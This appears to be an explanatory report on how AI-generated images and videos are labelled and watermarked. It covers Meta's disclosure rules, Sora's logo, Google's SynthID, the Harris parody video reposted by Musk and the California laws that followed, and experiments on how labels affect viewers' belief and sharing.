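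In May, Instagram introduced an optional "AI creator" label for profiles and said that using it would not affect distribution. By the end of August, profiles that feature an AI-generated person had to disclose this or lose their place in recommendations, according to MediaPost's *Instagram Limits Reach For Creator Profiles Without 'AI-Generated' Label*. Creators who appear as themselves and use AI tools did not need the label.

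On 2 December Meta extended this approach from profiles to individual posts on Instagram and Facebook. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* that the requirement now covers realistic images, which Meta had previously exempted, as well as video and audio. Meta exempts obviously unreal content, such as animated soap operas about fruit, and pictures with only minimal edits. If it detects a realistic AI post that the creator has not labelled, it tells the creator that "their content's reach is limited". The creator can make the post eligible for recommendations again by disclosing the AI use, or ask for a review.

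Repeat offenders risk restrictions on their whole profile or Page, according to *Facebook expands AI disclosures* (Hutchinson, 2026). Facebook is also replacing its "AI creator" tag with the plainer "AI-generated Page" and will limit the reach of Pages that regularly feature an AI-generated person without the tag.

In the terms used above, Meta is trying to raise d through its recommendations. The accounts that post most of this material publish AI videos in bulk and depend on being recommended. Stanusch and colleagues found no significant difference in engagement between labelled and unlabelled AI videos on TikTok in 2025, which suggests that many creators there left the label off out of indifference. They may well respond to even a mild penalty.

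The penalty applies only when Meta detects the AI use, and in March Instagram labeled 15 of 105 fresh images. Unless detection has improved a lot since then, the rule will mainly affect people whose files still contain marks Meta can read. Someone who screen-records an AI video and posts the copy has a good chance of escaping the penalty, whether or not they mean to. Limiting recommendations also does little to stop a clip from spreading through private messages.

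Harrison Dupré, who writes for Futurism, doubts that Meta will enforce the rule effectively. She points to realistic AI videos depicting child abuse that Futurism found Meta had repeatedly failed to remove. Meta employees also told The Guardian in November that the company's shift to automated moderation was a "mess". Meta disputes their account.

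## Sora's visible logo and Google's invisible watermark

When a copy has no metadata and its poster discloses nothing, the only marks left are those in the picture itself. OpenAI put a visible logo on its Sora videos, while Google adds a pattern that only software can detect.

### The logo on Sora videos

OpenAI released Sora 2 on 30 September 2025 and announced that "at launch, all outputs carry a visible watermark". The mark was a small cloud with cartoon eyes beside the word "Sora", and it moved around the frame throughout the clip. A logo in one corner is easy to lose by accident, as happened when a stranger cropped the hobbyist's flood video. Sora's moving logo was a good design against careless copying because cropping it out means losing most of the picture, and a screen recording captures it along with everything else.

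Sora's visible logo was easy to remove. 404 Media's *Sora 2 Watermark Removers Flood the Web* reported that half a dozen websites offered to remove it soon after the launch. The reporters tried three, and each erased the logo cleanly within seconds. *OpenAI's Sora*, by the news-reliability rating company NewsGuard, describes a free service that took about four minutes and left slight blurring where the logo had been. Tutorials reached YouTube, Reddit and TikTok within a week, according to Axios' *Spot a Sora fake, while you still can*. Hany Farid, who studies manipulated images at the University of California, Berkeley, told 404 Media that this was predictable because the same had happened to earlier generators.

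OpenAI opened Sora 2 and the higher-quality Sora 2 Pro to software developers on 6 October, according to TechInformed (2026), and Axios reported that Sora 2 Pro videos came without the visible logo. OpenAI's announcement had said that videos would carry the logo "at launch".

Copies without the logo spread widely. In one clip, a woman on a subway train proposes to the stranger beside her and he accepts. A TikTok copy without the logo got almost 5 million likes. Rachel Tobac, who runs the security company SocialProof Security, told 404 Media that many typically savvy commenters had believed it. She did not say why the copy had no logo, and one popular clip doesn't show what share of Sora clips circulated without one.

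People on X often ask chatbots whether a video is real, and NewsGuard later tested how much Sora's logo affected the chatbots' answers. For *AI Fools Itself*, Chomnalez and Marchl (2026) generated 20 Sora videos of false news claims and made a copy of each without the logo. They asked three chatbots whether each version was real and whether it was AI-generated, and counted a refusal to answer as a failure.

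| Chatbot | Failed with the logo | Failed without it |
|---|---|---|
| Grok (xAI) | 30% | 95% |
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | 7.5% | 92.5% |
| Gemini (Google) | 0% | 78% |

Only the logo had changed, so the chatbots were evidently relying on it. Grok also failed on some clips with the logo visible. It described one, about Pakistan supplying fighter jets to Iran, as a segment from "Sora News", which does not exist. A person who had never heard of Sora could make the same mistake, because the logo shows a product's name without indicating that the video is AI-generated.

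That weakness may grow, because fewer viewers will recognise the Sora name as time passes now that the product is gone. OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it would close Sora. The service used a lot of computing power when AI companies were short of it, and the research team would move to simulating the physical world for robotics, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). Barrington and Farid (2026), in *OpenAI Closing Its One-Stop AI Slop Shop Sora Is a Cautionary Tale*, cite an estimate that video generation cost OpenAI $15 million a day while interest in the app was falling. OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gives 26 April as the end of the app and website and 24 September as the end of developer access. The closure stopped the supply of new clips but didn't remove copies already on other platforms.

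Tobac and Farid thought companies should keep using visible watermarks even though services exist to remove them. Tobac called them the "bare minimum". Barrington and Farid also wanted every AI company to add an invisible watermark and every social media company to read it.

### How an invisible watermark is made

The best-documented invisible watermarking system in wide use is SynthID, which Google announced in August 2023. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) explains how Google built the version for pictures, which uses two neural networks. The embedder adds a pattern to a finished picture without visibly changing it. The detector gives any picture a score, which is high if the pattern seems to be present. Since the embedder needs only the finished picture, it works with any image generator, including another company's.

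Google trains the two networks together, in a loop:

1. The embedder *f* takes a picture *x* and produces a marked version, *f(x)*.
2. The training software applies a random change τ, such as a crop, a rotation or compression, to both versions.
3. The detector *g* judges both. It incurs a penalty if it misses the mark in the marked version or reports one in the unmarked version.
4. The software adjusts both networks to reduce the penalty and starts again with another picture and another change.

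In symbols, training looks for the *f* and *g* that minimise

E[ ℓ(g(τ(f(x))), +1) + ℓ(g(τ(x)), −1) ], subject to d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε

where E is the average over pictures and changes, ℓ is the penalty for a wrong answer, +1 means "marked" and −1 means "not marked". The function d measures how different two pictures look, and ε is the largest difference allowed. Without that limit, the embedder could stamp a large cross on every picture and the detector would never miss it.

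The random changes in step 2 make the mark durable. Compression usually discards the finest detail first, so a pattern hidden only there would disappear, and the penalty would push the embedder towards patterns that survive. Cropping likewise discourages patterns that sit in one corner. The mark can resist only changes similar to those in training, so choosing a good range of them is a large part of the work. Gowal and colleagues criticise earlier researchers for leaving out simple changes such as small rotations and mirror images.

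A stronger pattern survives more changes but is easier to see, so Google also has people check the results. In one study, raters looked for flaws in marked and unmarked versions of 1,000 AI-generated images, giving 10,000 ratings for each watermarking system. Pictures with little texture, such as logos and sketches, are especially hard to mark invisibly, and the developers say a system can leave nearly uniform images unmarked.

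### Misses and false alarms

The detector produces a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which it counts as a detection. A lower threshold catches more damaged watermarks but also flags more pictures that never had one.

Gowal and colleagues recommend setting the threshold with a large set of pictures known to be unmarked. For each new picture, the software counts how many in the set score at least as high, adds one, and divides by the size of the set plus one. If four of 9,999 unmarked pictures score at least as high as the new one, the result is 5/10,000, or 0.05%. A company willing to accept false alarms on 0.1% of unmarked pictures would then report a watermark. It can also set a second limit so that the tool gives no answer in doubtful cases.

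Even a 0.1% false positive rate produces many wrong flags on a large platform. Suppose the platform checks a million uploads, of which 10,000 carry the watermark, and the detector finds 99.72% of those. It will correctly flag 9,972 uploads and wrongly flag about 990 of the other 990,000, so roughly one flag in eleven will be wrong. A platform that labels people's posts would probably want a much stricter threshold than a journalist examining one suspicious picture.

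### What survives ordinary processing

Gowal and colleagues compared SynthID-O, a variant that Google offers to partners, with several published systems on 10,000 photographs. They applied 30 common changes to the images, first at random strengths and then at the harshest strength in each range. Every system had to keep false alarms to an average of 0.1% under the harshest changes. The table shows how many marks three of the systems still detected. The figures for TrustMark are rounded.

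| Change to the picture | SynthID-O | Watermark Anything (Meta) | TrustMark-Q (Adobe) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| All 30 changes, random strength | 99.98% | 90.62% | 79% |
| All 30 changes, harshest | 99.72% | 83.37% | 69% |
| Quality loss, harshest | 99.99% | 99.38% | 99.99% |
| Spatial changes such as rotation, harshest | 99.97% | 76.04% | 26% |
| Several changes combined, harshest | 98.06% | 55.96% | 21% |

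Because all three systems found every mark in unchanged pictures, these figures are close to what Jia and colleagues call durability. Lowering picture quality did little damage to any of the marks. Geometric changes did much more damage to Adobe's and Meta's marks, which matters because people often crop pictures to fit a screen.

The hidden message is more fragile than the mark itself. SynthID-O can store 136 bits, enough to identify the generator or point to a stored manifest. Under the harshest combined changes, the detector found 98% of the marks but read only 89% of the bits correctly, leaving about 14 errors in each message. A system that uses the message to look up a lost manifest must therefore reserve some bits for error correction. If a copy is heavily altered, software may still detect that AI made the picture but be unable to find its manifest.

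Google ran these tests on its own product, in a laboratory, using still photographs. No social media platform was involved, and a clip that has gone through three apps and a screen recording has been changed more times than the test images. *WARP* (2026), a benchmark of invisible image watermarks, also warns of a gap between laboratory performance and reliability in real media. One of its research questions is how far a second watermark can overwrite the first, which could happen by accident when companies each add their own.

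Evidence from outside Google is more limited and more mixed. Chomnalez and Marchl gave Gemini five images from Google's own generator after removing the visible watermark, and it identified all five as AI-generated. EBU Spotlight (2026), the verification service of the European Broadcasting Union, reports that SynthID's detector failed on a photograph of a screen showing a Google AI image. It also cites a Reuters analysis from July 2026 in which Meta's detector missed some of Meta's own images after cropping. Meta replied that it designed its watermark to survive common edits but that heavy cropping could destroy the signal.

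Watermarks are harder to preserve in video because platforms compress it more. *RobustSora* (Wang, Liu and Sun, 2025) reports that VideoMarkBench, a 2025 benchmark, found that common compression could weaken the detection of video watermarks even at moderate quality settings. Nemecek and colleagues are more optimistic about pictures in ordinary newsroom use, and describe invisible marks as persisting through recompression, format conversion and the loss of metadata. Researchers have also shown that determined people can remove many invisible watermarks, so the technique is much better at preventing accidental loss than deliberate removal.

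### Who can read the mark

A surviving mark helps a viewer only if someone with the right detector checks for it. According to company figures in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026), Google had marked more than 100 billion images and videos by May 2026, and people had used the check in its Gemini app 50 million times, or about once for every 2,000 marked items. Gowal and colleagues expected social networks and search engines to run detectors automatically on most of what people share, rather than curious individuals doing most of the checking.

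Until October 2026, anyone checking a file had to guess which company had made it. Gemini could read Google's mark but not OpenAI's, which is partly why it did badly on the Sora clips without logos. EBU Spotlight reviewed the companies' public detectors in late summer.

| Detector | What it recognises | Known gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Google (in the Gemini app) | Images, video and audio from Google's tools | Heavy compression or editing |
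| OpenAI | Images and audio from OpenAI's tools | All video, and content older than its watermark |
| Meta | Images, video and audio from Meta's tools | Some cropped images |
| TikTok | Images and video from TikTok, CapCut and other tools of its parent, ByteDance | Files with no metadata and a damaged watermark |

In August 2026, soon after Californian and European laws began to require detection tools, Indicator and the human rights group WITNESS tested what companies offered. They chose 13 companies with enough traffic to fall under the Californian law: Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Adobe, Midjourney, Mistral, TikTok, the maker of Grok, the avatar companies HeyGen and Synthesia, and the audio generators ElevenLabs and Suno. Seven appeared to have no dedicated public detector. The testers ran 243 tests, and only one of the six available detectors correctly identified every image from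 its own company's generator.

A perfect score is a demanding standard, since a detector that missed one image failed just as one that missed dozens did. But each tool only had to recognise its own company's output, which is the easiest task for a watermark detector. The seven missing detectors are the clearer failure, because without them the public would learn nothing from those companies' watermarks, even if the watermarks survived reposting.

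Companies began to share detection soon afterwards. On 7 October Google opened its SynthID Detector website to everyone (Kohli, 2026, *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*). The site recognises marks from Google, OpenAI, NVIDIA and the South Korean internet company Kakao, with Apple due to follow (Simons, 2026, *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*). Users must sign in with a Google, Apple or OpenAI account, and Google told Simons there was no way around this.

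The site makes it much easier to check a suspicious file, but it will normally find no watermark in output from Meta and ByteDance, which use their own. According to the site, "Watermark not detected" does not rule out AI. The site's advice is to upload the best copy available, but a good copy is hard to get for someone who received the clip in a family chat. The site has daily limits, and Rijo notes that its terms ban bulk checking by software, so a platform that wanted to check every upload would need a separate arrangement with Google.

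A clean result should be more reassuring when a larger share of synthetic pictures carry a mark that the site can read. Suppose half do and the detector makes no mistakes. A viewer who initially thought a picture was 50% likely to be synthetic should lower that estimate only to 33% after a clean result.

### False marks on real footage

Marks can also make genuine footage look synthetic. Fact-checkers at Annie Lab (2025) examined a video with the logo of Veo, Google's video generator, in the corner. They did not treat the logo as proof that the video was AI-generated, because anyone can add one to an authentic video. They relied instead on Google's image search, which returned the result "Made with Google AI".

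A false logo can also mislead software, including the classifiers that some platforms use on posts without readable marks. Wang and colleagues suspected that classifiers for AI video had partly learned to spot logos, and built the RobustSora benchmark to test this. They collected 3,000 genuine videos and 3,500 AI videos from five generators, including Sora 2. They trained ten classifiers on most of these and tested them on ordinary videos, AI videos with the logo removed, and genuine videos with a Sora 2 logo added.

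Removing the logos reduced the share of AI videos that the classifiers recognised by 3.7 to 9.4 percentage points. Adding false logos to genuine videos made eight of the ten classifiers 6.4 to 9.0 points less accurate on those videos. The other two, both versions of the general-purpose Qwen model, changed little. The best classifier wrongly flagged 13.6% of the genuine videos without the false logo and 22.2% with it.

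Erasing a logo means repainting part of the picture, and the repainting itself might have confused the classifiers. To test this, the researchers repainted an equally large patch elsewhere and left the logo alone. Accuracy fell by at most 2 points in the six classifiers they checked, compared with 5.5 to 9.1 points when they removed the logo. The drop after logo removal was also largest for Sora 2, at 11 to 14 points, compared with about 3 to 6 points for Pika and Open-Sora 2, whose marks were fainter or missing. Both results support the view that the classifiers were using the logo.

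The effect is moderate, and most genuine videos still passed with a false logo on them. But a company that tests a classifier on fresh files from a generator will overestimate how well it handles reposts that have lost the logo. Adding altered videos to the training set recovered 3 to 4 points. RobustSora covers only visible marks, so it doesn't show whether classifiers also pick up on invisible ones.

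Forging an invisible watermark is harder than pasting on a logo, but it could do more harm because people are more likely to trust the watermark. Gowal and colleagues worry about someone adding Google's mark to an incriminating picture that Google's tools did not make. They train the embedder to fit each pattern to its own picture, so that a pattern copied from one image should not work on another. They also suggest requiring a match in a database of fingerprints before confirming a result. They consider perfect security impossible and aim to make attacks require substantial resources.

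A real photograph can also acquire an authentic SynthID mark, because Google's tools mark pictures they edit as well as those they generate. For images, the detector website reports only whether a mark is present. A holiday photo with a lamp post removed by AI can therefore get the same result as an entirely AI-generated scene.

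## A parody of Kamala Harris reposted without its parody label

A disclosure in a caption is easier to lose than a logo in the video itself, because anyone who puts the video in a new post leaves the old caption behind. Elon Musk did this in July 2024, when he posted a parody of a Kamala Harris campaign advertisement on X, the social network he owns, without saying that it was a parody.

### One video in three posts

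Harris, then the US vice president and likely Democratic candidate for president, released her first campaign advertisement on 25 July. The next day Christopher Kohls, a conservative commentator who calls himself Mr Reagan, published his own version. He kept much of the footage and the "Harris for President" branding, added some genuine older clips of her, and replaced her narration with an AI clone of her voice. The cloned voice calls Harris "the ultimate diversity hire" and says that Joe Biden "exposed his senility at the debate".

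Kohls posted the video on X and YouTube under the title "Kamala Harris Campaign Ad PARODY", according to the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2024), the first ruling in a lawsuit he later brought. The fact-checking service VERIFY (2024) found that his YouTube description also called it a parody and that YouTube had added its own label. Musk shared the video on X the day Kohls published it, with a caption of three words and an emoji.

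| Post | What told viewers it was fake | Audience |
|---|---|---|
| Kohls on YouTube | "PARODY" in the title, an explanation in the description, YouTube's label for altered or synthetic content | About 360,000 subscribers |
| Kohls on X | "PARODY" in the title | About 80,000 followers |
| Musk on X | Nothing; the caption was "This is amazing" with a laughing emoji | 130 million views within about three days |

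The view count on Musk's post rose quickly. Platformer's *Welcome to the shitpost election* cites a New York Times figure of 98 million, and the Associated Press story *Elon Musk shares video with AI-generated voice of Kamala Harris* (Swenson, 2024) gives 123 million. A fuller version of that story, ABC News' *A parody ad shared by Elon Musk clones Kamala Harris' voice*, gives 130 million. These figures come from X and count views, not people. Even so, the post had more than 1,600 views for each of Kohls's followers on X.

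Musk shared the video with a different caption that left out Kohls's parody title. The title stayed on Kohls's own posts, so Platformer's statement that Musk "removed the label" is inaccurate. X's repost button would normally have shown Musk's followers Kohls's post with its title intact.

The audience changed along with the caption. People who follow Mr Reagan know his videos, so many of them would have understood the joke even without the title. Most of the people who saw Musk's post had probably never heard of Mr Reagan. Musk's caption did not claim that the advertisement was real, and the laughing emoji hinted at a joke. But Musk had endorsed Donald Trump earlier that month, so viewers could also have thought he was laughing at a real blunder by Trump's opponent.

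Two other AI-generated videos spread in a similar way in 2025. A video of an explosion reappeared on TikTok as footage from Iran, and a Sora clip of a subway proposal spread there without its logo. Both were harder to recognize as fake than the Harris video, because nothing in a realistic explosion or proposal suggests a joke, while a real Harris campaign advertisement was unlikely to call Biden senile. The new caption on the Iran video also made a false claim, which Musk's caption did not.

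### What X's rules said and what Musk added later

According to ABC News, X's policy barred users from posting fake, altered or misleadingly presented media if it could fool people and cause harm. It allowed memes and satire as long as they did not cause "significant confusion about the authenticity of the media". The Decoder reported that the rules called for X to flag or remove deceptively altered media that was likely to cause widespread confusion on public issues.

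Leiden University's *Does Elon Musk have to abide by his own code of conduct* (2024), which reports on an interview with the law professor Gerrit-Jan Zwenne, treats Musk's post as a breach because he added no disclaimer. The New York Times wrote more cautiously that it "would seem to run afoul" of the policy. That caution seems right because the policy's exception depends on how confused viewers were, so the same file can be acceptable when Kohls posts it and a violation when Musk does.

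By late Sunday, two days after his post, Musk had pinned Kohls's original to his profile and joked that parody is not a crime. Visitors to his profile could then see the parody title, but the first post still appeared in feeds without it. Some contributors to Community Notes, X's system of user-written annotations, proposed marking the first post as manipulated. None of their notes had appeared on it when the Associated Press reported 130 million views.

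Unlike Musk's repost, the original YouTube video still had its parody title and the words "altered or synthetic content" in March 2026, according to MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law*. The word "parody" explains why Kohls made the video, while "altered or synthetic" warns that the voice may not be Harris's. A platform label on Musk's post would have given viewers only the warning about the voice.

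### Whether viewers were fooled

Nobody appears to have surveyed the people who saw Musk's post, and observers disagreed about whether it fooled them. Hany Farid, a forensics expert at Berkeley, thought most people would not believe the voice was Harris's, but that using her voice made the video more powerful. Rob Weissman, co-president of the advocacy group Public Citizen, expected most people to believe the video was real because it matched things they had already heard about her. Indicator's *Faked Up 11* expressed doubt that anyone had been fooled, at least anyone a warning label would have helped.

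VERIFY noted that some commenters asked whether the video was real or AI-generated. They were uncertain rather than deceived, but their questions suggest that the parody was less obvious on Musk's account than on Kohls's.

The lawsuit is limited evidence of whether viewers would mistake the unlabeled video for real, because both sides had reasons to change their positions. Kohls told the Associated Press that the video was obviously a parody with or without a label. But to challenge a law against media that looks authentic, he needed the video to fall under it, and the judge accepted that ordinary people had mistaken the plaintiffs' satirical videos for real ones. California first argued that a voter could have concluded the Harris video was real, then later argued that the law didn't cover Kohls's work because satire does not purport to be authentic.

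### California's two laws

Governor Gavin Newsom wrote on X on 28 July that manipulating a voice in an advertisement like this one "should be illegal". On 17 September he signed two bills on election deepfakes, AB 2839 and AB 2655. Engadget's *Judge blocks new California law barring distribution of election-related AI deepfakes* (2024) reports that he announced the signing with a screenshot of a story about Musk's post. Kohls sued the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, within minutes, according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's case page, *Kohls v. Bonta*.

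AB 2839 barred anyone from knowingly and with malice distributing election material that showed a candidate doing or saying something they had not, if a reasonable person would take it for an authentic record and it was likely to harm the candidate's reputation or electoral prospects. The ban took effect 120 days before each election. Almost anyone who received the material could sue, and Spoto (2025), in *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge*, notes that users who reposted it were also at risk. Musk posted the Harris video 102 days before the election, so it would have fallen within the period if the law had been in force.

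AB 2839 allowed satire if it carried a notice that it had been manipulated for satire or parody. The notice had to stay on screen for the whole video, in letters at least as large as the largest other text. Being in the picture itself, the notice would have stayed with the video when Musk wrote a new caption, but it would also have covered Kohls's entire frame.

Judge John Mendez blocked nearly all of AB 2839 on 2 October 2024. Because the law restricted speech based on its subject and truth, he applied strict scrutiny, which requires a state to use the least restrictive means of serving a compelling interest. He accepted that California had a compelling interest in fair elections, but thought the state could rely on existing law, such as defamation, and on "counter speech", or answering false statements with true ones. He called the act "a hammer instead of a scalpel" and found that the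 on-screen notice would drown out the joke.

The judge left only one part of the law in force, a rule requiring audio to include a spoken disclosure at the start, at the end and every two minutes in between. He also suggested that a labelling rule might be constitutional if legislators wrote it narrowly enough.

His final ruling, the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025), was less encouraging. California asked him to drop only the font-size rule from the satire notice. He refused because the state would then require labels on jokes but not on more harmful fakes made in earnest. He wrote that a mandatory disclaimer for parody "would kill the joke". He also found the law too vague, partly because the state's lawyer would not say whether it covered the Harris video.

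Judge Mendez's reliance on counter speech is harder to accept on the facts of this case. The plaintiffs' expert had described Community Notes and Grok, the chatbot on X, as "scalable solutions" that were already in use. But the notes proposed for Musk's post did not appear while it was gaining views, and Grok later did badly when NewsGuard tested it on Sora videos that had lost their logo. Still, California had the burden of showing that less restrictive measures would fail, and Mendez held that it had not done so, so he did not have to find that these tools work well.

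His objection to the notice is stronger. Kohls could have put a small "PARODY" in one corner, and it would have stayed on the video when Musk changed the caption, without hurting the joke much. A small mark is easier to crop out than a large one, but Musk's repost lost the label through the new caption, not through cropping.

### The appeal over platform duties

AB 2655 required large platforms to give Californians a way to report deceptive election media, respond to each report within 36 hours, and remove or label media covered by the law within 72 hours. Candidates and officials could sue platforms that failed to comply. The law's text exempted satire and parody.

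Mendez held that Section 230, the federal law that protects online services from being treated as the publisher of their users' posts, overrides AB 2655. He reasoned that adding a label to a post resembles editing it, which is something publishers do. *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (US District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025) bars the state from enforcing AB 2655 against X and the video site Rumble, which had also sued. If higher courts agree, states will struggle to make platforms restore a lost parody label to a user's post.

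The plaintiffs' lawyers stressed the practical burden in Alliance Defending Freedom's *Answering Brief of Appellees Rumble Inc., Rumble Canada Inc., The Babylon Bee* (2026). Rumble receives about 12,000 hours of new video a day and moderates by hand. Its staff would have to know what at least 866 candidates in the 2026 elections had and had not said, and to recognise satire, on which reasonable people disagree. The brief argues one side of the case, but the difficulty is real, because a moderator who sees the Harris video only under Musk's caption is missing the parody label, just as viewers are.

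California appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, in September 2025. The appeal concerns only AB 2655. California filed its opening brief in January 2026, and X, Rumble, Kohls and the other plaintiffs answered in March. The appeal still appeared to be undecided in early December 2026.

Meanwhile, California has agreed not to enforce AB 2655 against any online service. The agreement ends if the Ninth Circuit throws out the judgment. Even if the state wins on Section 230, that would not settle the free speech objections, which Mendez did not decide for this law.

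The final order on AB 2839 protects only the three plaintiffs: Kohls, the satirical site The Babylon Bee and the commentator Kelly Chang Rickert. However, Mendez's reasoning applies to the whole law and would help anyone else the state tried to sue. The Los Angeles Times' *Judge blocks California law that targeted deepfake campaign ads* (2024) reported that a separate California law still required candidates and political committees to disclose AI in their advertisements. That law does not cover a commentator who posts a video on his own account or another user who reshares it.

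### Experiments with visuals out of context

The Harris video combined a cloned voice with genuine footage. Misleading videos are often made without AI. In 2019, clips spread on Facebook and Twitter that seemed to show Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, slurring her words. Researchers call such videos cheapfakes, meaning real footage made misleading by simple editing or a false caption.

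For *How persuasive are political cheapfakes disseminated via social media*, Hameleers, van der Meer and Vliegenthart (2025) ran two online experiments with representative samples of 874 and 733 people. They showed participants false political messages as text, with a still image or with misleadingly edited video, then measured the messages' credibility and their effect on support for the politician under attack. Participants found the video versions no more credible than the text or image versions. False messages could lower support for the politician whatever their form.

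Other users' reactions made a difference. When people online endorsed the cheapfakes, the messages could mislead participants and damage the politician's standing. This is relevant to reposting because a person who shares a clip approvingly both changes its caption and vouches for it. "This is amazing," the comment from Musk, who owns the platform, is an endorsement of some kind. But the experiments did not test a celebrity's repost of an AI parody, so they can only suggest that his approval made the video more persuasive.

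*Beyond textual disinformation*, a study by Hameleers and van der Meer, showed 982 US adults mock news articles in December 2023. The false stories were that a missile had hit MH370, the Malaysian airliner that disappeared in 2014, and that Vladimir Putin and Volodymyr Zelenskyy had reached a peace deal. Each appeared as text alone, with an AI-generated still image, or with a real video taken out of context. Half of these versions included a fact-check, and there were three control groups. Participants rated credibility and their willingness to engage on seven-point scales.

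For MH370, the story's format made no difference, and people found all the false versions less credible than genuine articles. For Ukraine, the real video was significantly more credible and engaging than text, but its advantage over the AI image was smaller or marginal. The AI images rarely did better than text or video on either subject. The researchers suggest that out-of-context video works best on a prominent, divisive subject for which plausible real footage exists. Ukraine fits, since viewers had seen many real clips of both leaders.

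The evidence against AI images being especially persuasive is limited. If the nine groups were equal in size, each had about 109 people, too few to reliably detect a difference between two groups smaller than about 0.4 standard deviations. The AI images were also stills from 2023, so the result is weak evidence about cloned voices or the video generators of 2026. The finding about real footage is more useful here because it involves no technology that could have improved since.

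Fact-checks reduced the credibility of the false stories by roughly the same amount whether the stories came as text, AI images or real video. A fact-checker can address the claim itself, while an "AI-made" label describes only how the picture was made. If a genuine clip of an old flood circulates as today's news, a perfect classifier will find no AI in it, the clip will carry no invisible watermark, and any manifest may correctly show that a camera recorded it. A viewer could easily take these accurate results as confirmation of the false caption.

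## Experiments on what viewers do with a label they can see

A label that stays with a copy still works only if viewers notice it, believe it and let it affect their judgement. Researchers can test these steps by showing some people a post with a label and others the same post without one. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025, PNAS Nexus) reports two such experiments with 7,579 Americans.

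### Belief and sharing in two American experiments

Each participant saw one social media post containing an AI-generated image that journalists or fact-checkers had already identified as misleading. The researchers used 14 such posts with 3,223 participants in October 2023, and 29 posts with 4,356 participants in December. Some participants saw a label, which was a small banner below the image. Participants first said how likely they would be to share, like, comment on or look into the post. After an unrelated task meant to take their minds off the post, they rated how much they believed its main claim.

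In October the researchers tried four labels. "AI-Generated" told viewers that AI had made the media, "Artificial" that someone had edited or digitally altered it, "Manipulated" that someone had altered or fabricated it, and "False" that independent fact-checkers had reviewed it.

All four labels lowered belief. "AI-Generated" lowered it by 0.14 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely people's answers vary), enough to move a typical viewer from the middle of the unlabelled group to about its 44th percentile. "Manipulated" lowered it by 0.27 and "False" by 0.23, though the gap between "False" and "AI-Generated" could be due to chance.

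The "AI-generated" label barely changed people's willingness to share, which fell by 0.04 standard deviations in October and 0.07 in December. Neither drop was statistically distinguishable from zero. The three October labels that did not mention AI all reduced sharing. Wittenberg and colleagues note that people share things for reasons other than accuracy, such as entertainment.

This combination can be a problem when content is reshared. Someone who reads the label on the hobbyist's flood video may stop believing it but still share it as a curiosity, in a copy without the label.

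### How it was made, or whether it may mislead

In December the researchers separated two messages that the October labels had mixed. A process label tells viewers how the content was made, and a harm label warns that it may mislead them. Participants saw one kind, both or neither. The table shows the change in belief, in standard deviations, compared with no label. The figures for single-message labels follow from the average effects the researchers report.

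| What the label said about how the image was made | No warning | With "could mislead people" |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | −0.21 |
| Edited or digitally altered | −0.17 | −0.28 |
| Generated using artificial intelligence | −0.23 | −0.34 |

The combined labels worked best, but their effect was smaller than the sum of the individual labels' effects. Even the strongest label moved a typical viewer only to about the 37th percentile. People also used the plain AI label to judge whether content was true, though the label doesn't indicate that.

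Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026), in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, tested two label wordings on 877 German Instagram users in April 2025 and found no difference between them. The "AI-generated" label lowered people's belief that the pictured event had happened by 0.27 standard deviations, and the "Misleading" label lowered it by 0.28. But the explanatory text under "Misleading" also mentioned AI, so the study compared a label about how the content was made with one that also called it misleading.

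Neither experiment tested a difference between the two labels that matters for resharing. "AI-generated" stays true whatever caption is added to the video, so software can pass the label from copy to copy. Whether a video is "misleading" depends on the claim made with it, so somebody has to judge each repost separately. That label would have been unfair on the hobbyist's original post but accurate on the stranger's.

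### Noticing the label and believing it

Some participants in Wittenberg and colleagues' study said they missed the banner at first, although they had only one post to look at. The researchers expected people to miss it more often in a busy feed. They suggested that a screen covering the image until the viewer continues might help, though it has drawbacks.

Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues (2026) recorded the brain activity and eye movements of 30 people looking at faces in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*. Some faces were labelled "Made with AI" or "Made by a human", and others had no label. Labelled faces produced a stronger brain response within about a third of a second. Participants also made more and shorter glances at labelled faces, but did not look at them for longer overall. Where a platform puts the label may therefore affect how much attention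 viewers have left for the picture.

Labels that misstated a face's origin prompted a later response that psychologists associate with re-evaluation. However, the researchers had chosen AI faces that raters reliably recognised as synthetic, which may be why participants reacted to the mismatch. Viewers would have much less reason to question a missing or wrong label on a convincing fake.

The design of a label affects viewers' trust in it more than it affects their behaviour. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions*, showed 105 people AI images with basic, moderate or very detailed labels. Participants found the more detailed labels more transparent but did not engage differently with the posts.

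People can believe a label and still find the message just as persuasive. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, gave 1,601 Americans written arguments about policies such as geoengineering and drug imports. The texts were labeled as the work of an expert AI model, labeled as the work of a human expert, or left unlabeled. Although 92% of those shown a label believed it, the messages were about equally persuasive in all three conditions.

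That result is not very surprising, because an argument for importing drugs is as good or bad as its reasons, whoever wrote it. But a picture of a flooded metro persuades people because it seems to record an event, and learning that AI made it removes that reason to believe it. Experiments with text are therefore a poor guide to how labels on fake footage affect viewers.

A British experiment falls between the two because it used a news article with a picture. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) used a random sample of 3,861 adults in mid-2024, so its results describe the public better than those of opt-in online panels. Participants read a mock BBC article about universal basic income. For about half of them, the article ended with an "AI" icon and a sentence saying that ChatGPT had generated the report.

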